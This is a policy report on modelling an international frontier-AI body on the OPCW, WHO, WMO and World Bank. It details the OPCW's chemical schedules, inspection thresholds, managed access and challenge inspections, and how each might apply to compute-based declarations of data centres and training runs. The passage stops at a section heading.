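# The OPCW, WHO, WMO and World Bank as Models for an International Body Governing Frontier AI

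## What an international AI body might do, and why existing organisations serve as models

An international body for frontier AI would be an organisation through which states jointly govern the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their development. The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss AI policy, but neither can inspect a laboratory or order it to stop work. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up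 guardrails for AI* (2026).

Such a framework needs staff to run it, and states would have to decide what the staff do, who instructs and pays them, and what happens to a country that breaks the rules. States have settled questions like these before, for nuclear fuel, air travel, epidemics and much else, so people who design AI bodies usually begin with an existing organisation. This report considers four. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the chemical industry to check that states are keeping a ban on chemical weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO) can raise a formal international alarm about a disease. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) coordinates the exchange of weather data, even between rival states. The World Bank Group lends to governments with conditions attached.

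### Reasons for acting internationally

Advocates of international action on AI point to risks that cross borders, competition between states and unequal access to the technology. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues set out all three in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that an international AI body would have to govern.

A model that a company releases in one country soon has users in many others, and a cyberattack or a toxic chemical designed with its help can do harm anywhere. A government with strict rules at home is therefore still exposed to harm that lax rules abroad allow. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the state that adopts it. In June 2026, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", with or without a malicious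 user, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

Governments are reluctant to slow their own AI developers unilaterally because they fear that a rival will overtake them and gain a geopolitical advantage. An agreement can ease this fear only if each side can see that the other is keeping it. This explains the interest in verification, which means checking, through declarations, monitoring or inspection, that members keep their promises.

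The argument from unequal access starts from disparities in AI governance and computing power. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 members belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. By the advisory body's rough measure, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. At the Barbados summit where Guterres made his November appeal, participants proposed that regions share pools of AI chips, Xinhua reported.

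These reasons call for different organisations. Shared risk is a reason to set common safety standards, rivalry is a reason to appoint inspectors whom both sides trust, and unequal access is a reason to provide chips, money and training. The reasons can also conflict, because an organisation that spreads powerful systems for fairness may put dangerous ones into more hands. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

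These reasons also don't show that states need a new organisation. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of earlier proposals, describes several alternatives. A large state or bloc can regulate at home and let its rules spread abroad through trade. Governments can apply existing international law to AI or widen an existing agency's mandate. Designers can also invent an institution with no precedent. Maas and Villalobos warn that states have come to prefer extending existing institutions to founding new ones, and that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often fail to account for this.

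The UN's advisory body reported in 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It also named developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to an owner, or signs of "superintelligence". It added that, because AI develops quickly, a response that waits for a threat to appear may come too late. It suggested that such an agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses, among other tasks. It named the OPCW among the agencies whose experience could help, and the WHO's disease surveillance as a model for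 sharing information about AI incidents.

### The parts of an international organisation

Most international organisations have a founding treaty that sets out their purpose, their membership and the decisions each organ may make. They usually have three organs. A plenary of all members meets at intervals, approves the budget and elects people to office. A smaller council governs between those meetings. A secretariat of permanent staff, led by a director-general or secretary-general, does the daily work.

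The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel, is a useful example. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), a survey of what UN bodies could contribute to governing AI, describes how it works. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, which elects the Council. The Council adopts a technical standard by a two-thirds majority, and members must then comply unless they register disapproval or notify ICAO of a difference. Because this opt-out rule treats silence as consent, a standard can take effect without 190 or so separate ratifications.

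Many organisations give their members equal votes, but some reserve council seats for states with advanced capabilities in the field. Others weight votes by money, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does on strategic matters. Choosing a system for AI would be difficult because very few countries host frontier developers. Those countries would hardly accept being outvoted on their own industry, while the rest would insist on having a vote.

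Organisations also differ in how binding their decisions are. A treaty obligation binds the states that ratify it, whereas states are free to ignore a recommendation. The difference is smaller in practice. According to the white paper, ICAO, the WHO and the International Maritime Organization have no legal power of enforcement, yet many countries write their standards into national law. American regulators can bar flights that fall short of ICAO standards from the country's airspace, so the penalty comes from a member that controls something others want. Ho and colleagues suggest that members of an AI organisation do the same by refusing AI imports from countries it has not certified. An organisation can also work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has no founding treaty and relies on peer review and the damage to reputation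 that follows a bad result.

International organisations are funded mainly by assessed contributions, which members must pay according to an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions, which donors often give for a specific purpose. The mix affects how independent an organisation can be. Assessed contributions let a secretariat hire inspectors and plan years ahead, though a large member can still hurt it by paying late or leaving. Voluntary contributions can grow faster, but they let donors fund only the programmes they like. The amount of money also matters if the organisation is to do its own technical work. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

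### Seven models and four imagined organisations

Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by function into seven models. For each model, they listed the examples that writers on AI usually cite and others that seemed promising but had received little attention. All four organisations introduced above are among the neglected examples.

| Model | What the body does | Usual example | Which of the four |
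|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts agree on, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | WMO |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps governments agree on a response, often through non-binding norms | G7, G20 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states apply them | World Trade Organization, ICAO | World Bank |
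| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous production or spread, by bans, licences or inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency | OPCW |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board | WHO |
| International joint research | Pools money and talent for one scientific project | CERN | None |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gives poorer states or people a technology they lack | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None |

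Ho and colleagues first listed eight functions that might need to be performed internationally, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, then grouped them into four hypothetical organisations. A Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to assess what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and give access to countries that could not otherwise get them. An AI Safety Project would supply leading researchers with models and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

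The paper identifies weaknesses in each proposal. The Commission would have little settled research to summarise, and governments might try to distort its findings. The Governance Organization would set standards slowly for a technology that changes quickly, and would have to give states a reason to join, such as members-only access to AI or compute. The Collaborative might find that access does little for countries without the infrastructure and training to use it. The Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the risky systems, and those companies might refuse to hand over their models.

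The two schemes mostly match, except on emergency response. Ho and colleagues do not include warning of emergencies among their eight functions, and none of their four organisations would do it.

Both schemes date from 2023, at the start of the debate, and offer terms for discussing an international AI body without designing one. Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals were vague about the features an institution would need in order to work. A year later the UN white paper, which drew on a survey of 45 UN bodies, concluded that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach". It also cautioned that AI differs from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, where the consensus on safety follows decades of coordination. An aircraft may not fly until it meets every safety criterion, whereas governments still disagree about safety thresholds for AI while developers release new models at record rates.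 The lessons the white paper considered transferable were practical: how many staff an audit takes and with what skills, what goes on the checklist, what follows a failed audit, how members vote on a standard, and how many years adoption takes.

Later writers have also mostly borrowed particular functions rather than whole institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that many authors argue against copying any single institution, and that several would combine functions from more than one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency, dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization and epidemic reporting from the WHO. If mechanisms can be borrowed without the organisations that house them, it is useful to study how each mechanism works and what it depends on.

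### Where the four organisations fall

The OPCW's classification under enforcement is the most straightforward of the four. Its treaty contains a clear prohibition, its inspectors check compliance, and it has confronted a member that broke the rules. It has also attracted more interest since 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an argument that the chemical weapons regime's control of precursors, the ingredients used to make the weapons, is a strong analogy for governing AI through compute.

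The table lists the WHO under emergency response because of one mechanism, its Director-General's power to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Much of the WHO's other work belongs elsewhere in the table. For example, it evaluates vaccines against international standards, and its staff inspect manufacturing sites as part of that evaluation.

The WMO and the World Bank fit their categories more loosely. Maas and Villalobos give the WMO one sentence under scientific consensus, because it monitors weather and climate and makes the information available. Gathering data differs from judging what experts agree on, and the same review later lists the WMO among data-gathering organisations, a type it does not examine. The World Bank appears under policy coordination because conditions on its loans indirectly shape domestic policy. It is also listed among organisations that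 carry out policies or deliver services. The second category may matter as much as the first for AI, since a body that financed compute in poorer countries would distribute access and influence policy with the same money.

### The usual comparison: the International Atomic Energy Agency

People who propose a global regulator for AI are most often thinking of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States founded it in 1957 to help countries with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they would not use it for weapons. Its inspectors verify those guarantees. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a board of 35 states, with 13 seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology and 22 filled by the General Conference through elections. If the board finds a breach, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council,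 but the agency cannot impose penalties itself. After an opposition group, rather than the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the agency investigated and reported, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran cut back its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

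Critics of an "IAEA for AI" raise two objections that bear on its design. The first is that the IAEA developed slowly. It adopted its first safeguards document, the basis for its inspections, in 1961, took a leading part in non-proliferation only with the treaty of 1968, and gained broader inspection powers in 1997, forty years after its founding. The second is that AI is harder to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count. Without such a measure, an AI agency could copy the IAEA's structure but would lack the kind of evidence its inspectors rely on.

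The OPCW, WHO, WMO and World Bank each work differently from the IAEA. The OPCW has to inspect private companies that make ordinary products and guard their trade secrets. AI developers are in a similar position, whereas nuclear weapons depend on scarce materials that states largely control. At the WHO, an international official can declare an emergency, while under a 1986 convention the state that suffers a nuclear accident gives the notice. The WMO's daily exchange of data does not require accusations or inspectors, and the World Bank gets its influence from what it can offer or withhold. These differences do not make the four organisations better models overall, since the IAEA has had to deal with states seeking a decisive military advantage and a body like the WMO has not.

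### What to ask of each organisation

Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements by their purpose, the powers of their central bodies, how members governed them, and what happened when a member cheated. The same comparison works for organisations in health, weather and finance. The Biological Weapons Convention shows why a body's powers and its members' cheating should be examined together. The treaty bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme while bound by it, which defectors later revealed.

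Two further questions matter for an AI body. The first is who pays for it, whether they must, and what they can demand in return. The second is what would have to be true of AI for the mechanism to work. For example, an alarm works only if somebody notices the emergency and is willing to report it, and conditions on access work only if the recipient cannot easily get the technology elsewhere.

Inspectors need something they can find, and for AI the leading candidate is the large data centre. Ho and colleagues thought that big frontier projects might be easier to track because they use so much compute. They also cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that takes a large data centre to train today would need a hundredth of the compute in four years. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites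 could track the frontier but miss a growing number of smaller developers catching up with it.

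## How the OPCW inspects the chemical industry

Companies use ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas to make pesticides, plastics and ink, and they handle these chemicals in thousands of plants, too many to monitor constantly. The 1993 *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which created the OPCW, therefore requires each government to declare its relevant plants, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check that the declarations are true.

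### Members, organs and money

The treaty came into force in 1997, and Wasil and colleagues counted 193 member states in 2024. A state that joins the treaty automatically belongs to the OPCW, and the other members cannot expel it. All members meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties, which approves the budget, elects the council and appoints the director-general. Each member has one vote. The chair first seeks consensus and must postpone a contested vote by 24 hours to allow more bargaining. If members still cannot agree, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

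Between these meetings, an Executive Council of 41 states, elected for two years, supervises the work. Western Europe and other states, a group that includes the United States, has ten seats. Africa and Asia have nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat rotates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in each region. The Council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of its whole membership, to decide matters of substance, so no country has a veto.

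This formula keeps industrial states consistently represented without weighted voting. It would fit AI less well because applying it region by region would reserve seats for several countries with no frontier AI to inspect.

The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. Its director-general serves four years and can serve one further term. Neither the director-general nor the inspectors may take instructions from any government, including their own.

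Members pay for this work through assessed contributions based on the United Nations scale. The OPCW (2024) budgeted about €87.6 million for 2025. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing. The main cause was unpaid American dues, according to Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). She warned that she would have to pause planned operations from 1 December unless the overdue money arrived soon, according to an account of her speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026).

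The other members have little leverage over a large debtor. A member loses its vote only once it owes two full years' dues, and the Conference can waive that penalty if the cause is beyond the member's control. An AI inspectorate with the same scale of dues would depend heavily on the country that hosts many of the laboratories it inspects.

The number of inspections had fallen before this crisis. Until the COVID-19 pandemic, the secretariat carried out 241 a year at industrial and other permitted facilities. India (2025) told the Conference that the secretariat planned only 210 for 2026, with a return to 241 in 2027. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the Executive Council, India argued that the OPCW could afford all 241 without a budget increase.

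### A ban by purpose and three lists

The treaty counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as fuel. A water company may therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas in a bomb is a chemical weapon. Because the ban does not depend on a list of chemicals, it also covers those that have not been invented yet.

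But inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine what states declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, and inspectors and on-site instruments monitor the facilities that make them. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that companies may produce in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

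Further rules cover plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Type of chemical | A state declares a site above | Inspectors may visit a site above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
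| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemicals, while the thresholds for the other two groups apply only to production. The host government can agree to extend a visit.

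### From declaration to report

The OPCW deals with governments and has no direct authority over companies. Every member must therefore set up a national authority and pass criminal laws that apply the chemical weapons ban to its people and businesses. Britain's national authority is DESNZ, the energy department, which gets its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

National authorities collect figures from companies and send the OPCW an annual declaration of the past year's activities within 90 days after the year ends. For Schedule 2 and 3 plants, they must also declare the activities expected in the coming year at least 60 days before it begins. If a company later plans additional activities, the national authority must declare them at least five days before they start.

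The secretariat then chooses which plants to visit. For Schedule 2 sites, it considers the risk posed by the chemical, the plant and the activities there, and it times its visits so that operators cannot predict them exactly. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, it selects sites at random, weighted by geographical balance and by what it knows about each plant.

When the team arrives, plant staff brief it for up to three hours. The inspectors may then interview employees, with government representatives present, and ask for photographs and samples, which plant staff normally take. Inspectors may never operate the plant. Government officers escort the inspectors. India's National Authority, for example, instructs its escorts both to clear up the inspectors' doubts and to protect the plant's confidential information.

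Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team gives its preliminary findings in writing to a host representative, who countersigns them to acknowledge their contents. A final report, limited to facts that bear on compliance, follows within ten days and stays confidential. If the secretariat still has doubts after consulting the government, it must inform the Executive Council.

### A plant that makes 250 tonnes of phosgene

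Suppose a company makes 250 tonnes of phosgene in a year at a single site. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, its government must declare the site because output exceeds 30 tonnes. The declaration gives the address, the owner, the site's main activities and the purposes of production. It gives output only as a range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

Because production also exceeds 200 tonnes, the secretariat can select the site for routine inspection. If the site had produced 150 tonnes, the government would still have declared it, but it would have faced no routine inspection as a Schedule 3 site. At 25 tonnes, it would not have appeared in the Schedule 3 declarations.

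A site's chance of being inspected depends on how many other sites the country has. Each year the OPCW may inspect three sites plus 5 per cent of those a country declares under Schedule 3 and the rules for unlisted chemicals, up to a limit of 20 inspections. A country with 60 such sites could receive six inspections. If all 60 were large enough to qualify and equally likely to be selected, the phosgene plant would be inspected about once in ten years. A country reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 the average interval would be 50 years.

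If the plant is selected, the government gets at least 120 hours' notice and the inspectors have 24 hours on site. They check that the plant's activities match the declaration and, in particular, that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can look at storage areas, feed lines, the outside of reaction vessels, control equipment and waste treatment, and they may test samples for undeclared chemicals. The notice period would give an operator who was breaking the rules at least five days to clean up, although traces might remain.

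DESNZ describes the process as a way to build confidence and deter violations. Inspecting a sample of plants can do little more than that. An operator who fears a random visit may comply, but other states can learn little from a clean record about what a particular plant did in a given year.

### Managed access and confidentiality

A chemical company with no weapons to hide may still fear that inspectors will see trade secrets, such as a catalyst or a production method. The treaty protects such secrets through managed access. Its drafters wrote the detailed rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice in another's territory, and extended these rules to parts of routine inspections.

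Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, so that inspectors can tell whether a sample contains nerve agent without learning what else it contains.

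In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. National security can justify restrictions on access, but a host may not use it to conceal a violation.

An annex on confidentiality governs how the OPCW handles the information it receives. The secretariat may require only the minimum information it needs, and its staff see confidential material only if their work requires it. Plans and photographs needed for inspecting a single plant can stay locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the treaty's own ban on disclosure also continues after they leave. The director-general investigates suspected leaks, disciplines those responsible and, in serious cases, can waive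 their immunity so that courts can act. The OPCW itself accepts no liability for leaks by its staff.

### Why companies and governments accepted inspection

The treaty's trade rules gave states a practical reason to join. Since 2000, members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. Before selling a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member, an exporter's government must obtain a certificate from the importing state. In it, the importing state names the quantities and end users and promises that the end users will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. Members also promise not to maintain trade restrictions on peaceful chemistry that conflict with the treaty. As more countries joined, those that stayed outside lost access to more of the market.

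Governments and chemical companies ran trial inspections at working plants while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, and at a conference in Canberra in 1989 industry representatives endorsed a ban on chemical weapons. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty, because its trade restrictions would otherwise have applied to American exporters. Businesses benefit from several of the final rules, including the broad tonnage ranges, the 24-hour limit on most visits and the cap of two routine inspections a year at any one site.

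AI companies would find a similar agreement harder to accept than chemical companies did. Most chemical firms did not make weapons, so the ban required only some paperwork and an occasional inspection. Limits on frontier training would restrict the product that the inspected companies are competing to build.

The United States set its own conditions for accepting inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. Inspectors also need a warrant if a site's owner does not consent.

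The warrant rule fits the treaty, which lets a host take account of constitutional limits on searches. The other two conditions fit badly. Members promised to admit inspectors, not just to consider admitting them. The general rules also let inspectors send samples to at least two designated laboratories if they consider it necessary, though the ban on exporting samples matters less at Schedule 3 plants, where the host can refuse outside analysis anyway. If Congress attached the same conditions to an AI agreement, they would apply to many of the world's most important AI sites.

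### How the rules follow the science

Two parts of the OPCW treaty are meant to keep it up to date. The director-general appoints a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, and members can change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. The treaty's articles can be amended only if no state votes against the change at a conference and every state that voted for it then ratifies it.

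When a member proposes a change to the schedules, the Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the Council recommends approval and no member objects in the following 90 days, the change passes. If anyone objects, the Conference decides. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, so even an unopposed proposal can take about a year.

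Members first changed the schedules in November 2019, more than 22 years after the treaty came into force. The four new entries in Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020 and included Novichok nerve agents, the group that includes the poison used in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Using these agents as weapons was already illegal because the treaty bans chemicals according to their purpose, but Schedule 1 declarations and inspections did not apply to them until they were listed.

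AI may make such gaps harder to close. The board's working group on AI, with 15 experts from 14 countries, met in The Hague and Shanghai during 2025 with funding from the United States and the European Union. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that software for planning chemical reactions and predicting toxicity speeds up legitimate research but could also help people design harmful chemicals faster and with less expertise. Automated laboratories that customers control remotely could change the signs of a weapons programme, because the work would depend less on skilled chemists.

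The experts made 16 recommendations, some of which would help the inspectors directly. The secretariat would build an AI system that turns declarations into searchable data, with a person reviewing every record, and would look for ways to detect inconsistencies automatically. It would also hire data scientists and software engineers. To address misuse, the experts want the secretariat to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, warn them of the risks, and draw up indicators of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries.

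One recommendation is for the secretariat to explore using AI to search for new routes to known chemical weapons, especially routes that start from chemicals not on the schedules. If there are many such routes, a weapons programme could avoid the listed precursors. The ban would still apply, but checks based on the schedules would miss more violations because inspectors would have less reason to visit the plants involved.

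The advisory board drew attention to growing chemical databases in 2012 and discussed AI applications at a workshop in 2017, but its first working group on AI began only in 2025. That group concluded that no single assessment could keep up with the field and asked for continued monitoring. The group's advice is not binding, and the OPCW received it in a year when it could not collect its full budget.

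### Declared data centres and training runs

An AI agency modelled on the OPCW would have governments declare large data centres and the training runs that companies carry out in them. It would set thresholds by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as the OPCW sets them by tonnage. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already uses a compute threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

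Much of the OPCW's declaration system would transfer easily to frontier AI. Governments could declare a planned training run before it starts, as they do for expected chemical production, and report compute in broad ranges to protect commercial plans. A lower threshold could trigger a declaration and a higher one an inspection. The AI agency might not need to choose sites at random, because there are far fewer data centres capable of frontier training than chemical plants. But it would need to drop the OPCW's cap on inspections per country, because so many of these data centres are in the United States and China.

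Compute thresholds would go out of date quickly, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls from year to year. The amount of nerve agent needed to kill someone does not, and the OPCW's 30-tonne declaration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals has stood since 1993. The inspection threshold for those chemicals is 6.7 times as high. If compute thresholds had the same ratio, and the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a capability that now needs just enough compute to trigger an inspection would fall below the declaration threshold in about 20 months. Changing the rules by the OPCW's procedure could take a year of that time. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more sites and more companies doing ordinary business.

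AI inspectors would also find less to examine. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent by its molecular structure, whereas the same chips can be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. With five days' notice, an operator could stop a training run and alter the records. Continuous monitoring, which the OPCW applies at Schedule 1 facilities, would therefore suit AI better than the brief visits it makes to most of the chemical industry, but it would be more intrusive than anything most chemical companies have agreed to.

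Managed access could help protect an AI developer's secrets. The most valuable of these is usually the model weights, the numbers set by training that make the system work. Chemical inspectors rely on the host to take samples and operate equipment while they watch. An AI company could similarly run an agreed test on its own computers and show inspectors only the result, without the weights leaving the building. But chemical inspectors can also bring their own instruments and have samples checked in independent laboratories. AI inspectors would need an equally good way to confirm that the company had tested the right model and reported the result honestly.

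A leak would also do more damage, because someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it, while someone who steals a chemical process still needs a plant and raw materials. Developers would be unlikely to accept an inspectorate that bears no liability for leaks. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States has before rejected a proposed verification method for biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. They expect states to accept more openness about AI if those states believe the danger is greater.

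Copying an AI model leaves no shortfall for inspectors to find. If someone diverts a tonne of a Schedule 2 chemical, the plant's figures for production, consumption and shipments should no longer add up, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. Copying also weakens trade restrictions. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to states outside an agreement, much as they refuse to sell Schedule 2 chemicals, but model weights can cross borders over the internet, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

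A ban by purpose would avoid some of these difficulties because it would apply to harmful uses of any model, however little compute went into it. It would work best against people who mean harm. A general-purpose model has many uses, so an inspector could not check whether a company holds more of it than its stated purpose requires. The ban would also miss a developer who accidentally trains a dangerous system while intending to sell a useful product.

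Even a well-designed declaration system starts from what governments choose to declare. A state that meant to cheat would leave its data centre off the list, and routine inspectors would have no reason to go there unless another government or an informant found it.

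## How the OPCW dealt with suspected violations

The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at sites that the other government has not declared. The accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. When Syria and Russia came under suspicion, governments used other methods, some of which they had to invent during the crisis.

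### The challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should first try to clear up doubts about compliance by asking each other, and a state that is asked must answer within ten days. A member may still request a challenge inspection without asking first. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time, naming the suspected violation and giving the information behind its suspicion.

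The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, at least 31 of its 41 members (three-quarters) must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Reluctant members can block most Council decisions by withholding their votes, but here withholding votes helps the inspection go ahead.

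The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then delay them by disputing the boundary of the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the government up to 36 hours to bring the team to the boundary it proposes, and negotiations there can last another 72. The inspectors may therefore wait 108 hours after landing to get inside. With the 12 hours' notice, that makes five days, which is as long as the notice for a routine visit to a phosgene plant and much longer than it takes to get access to most declared plants.

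The treaty has rules meant to stop the host from using the delay to remove evidence. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the boundary. They may search departing lorries, subject to managed access, but not people or private cars. They may also sample air and soil around the boundary.

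Once inside the site, inspectors have 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to more. Their final report, due within 30 days of the inspection, must describe how far that state cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

### Why nobody has asked for one

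Ralf Trapp, a chemist who worked in the OPCW's secretariat for 13 years, writes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that governments seem to have avoided the procedure in Syria because they considered a formal accusation too risky politically. A failed inspection could also have damaged the procedure, which nobody had tried before.

The rules give an accusing government further reasons to hesitate. The information it must supply may reveal how its intelligence services work. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can present the result as proof of innocence, even if it moved the evidence before the inspection.

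Some lawyers think governments should have risked requesting a challenge inspection in Syria. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed sites they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection could have tested the intelligence about that target before the bombing, though it could not have punished Syria for the attack.

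The secretariat still prepares for challenge inspections, though members may never request one. In 2003 members asked it to stay ready and to report any problems, and it was still sending them updates in 2022, including the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022). It is hard to tell whether the threat of inspection deters anyone. A government that has watched others avoid the procedure even during a war involving chemical weapons has little reason to expect an inspection at its own sites.

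### Syria joins and keeps some of its weapons

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria was not yet a member of the OPCW. Western governments threatened to bomb Syria. To avert the bombing, its ally Russia negotiated a deal with the United States that required Syria to give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. Syria submitted its accession on 14 September and became a member a month later. The UN Security Council backed the plan with a binding resolution.

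During its civil war, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. It admitted to having chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet. While the war continued, a joint mission of the OPCW and the UN disabled the declared factories and took about a year to eliminate the declared stockpile, much of which was destroyed abroad.

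By 2014 there were reports of new attacks, and the inspectors doubted that Syria had declared everything. The director-general set up two new teams by agreement with Syria instead of using the treaty's formal procedures. A fact-finding mission investigated whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and a second team questioned Syrian officials about gaps in the declaration. Trapp sees this as a sign that the OPCW could adapt, but argues that because members had never negotiated the teams' mandates, the work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and opponents could more easily accuse the investigators of bias.

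The Executive Council gave members an easier route in its 2013 decision on Syria. The secretariat had to inspect any suspicious site that a member identified, unless the director-general considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such a visit. Nobody used this power either, but the fact-finding mission had deployed to Syria 112 times by the end of 2022, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

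### Naming the attackers

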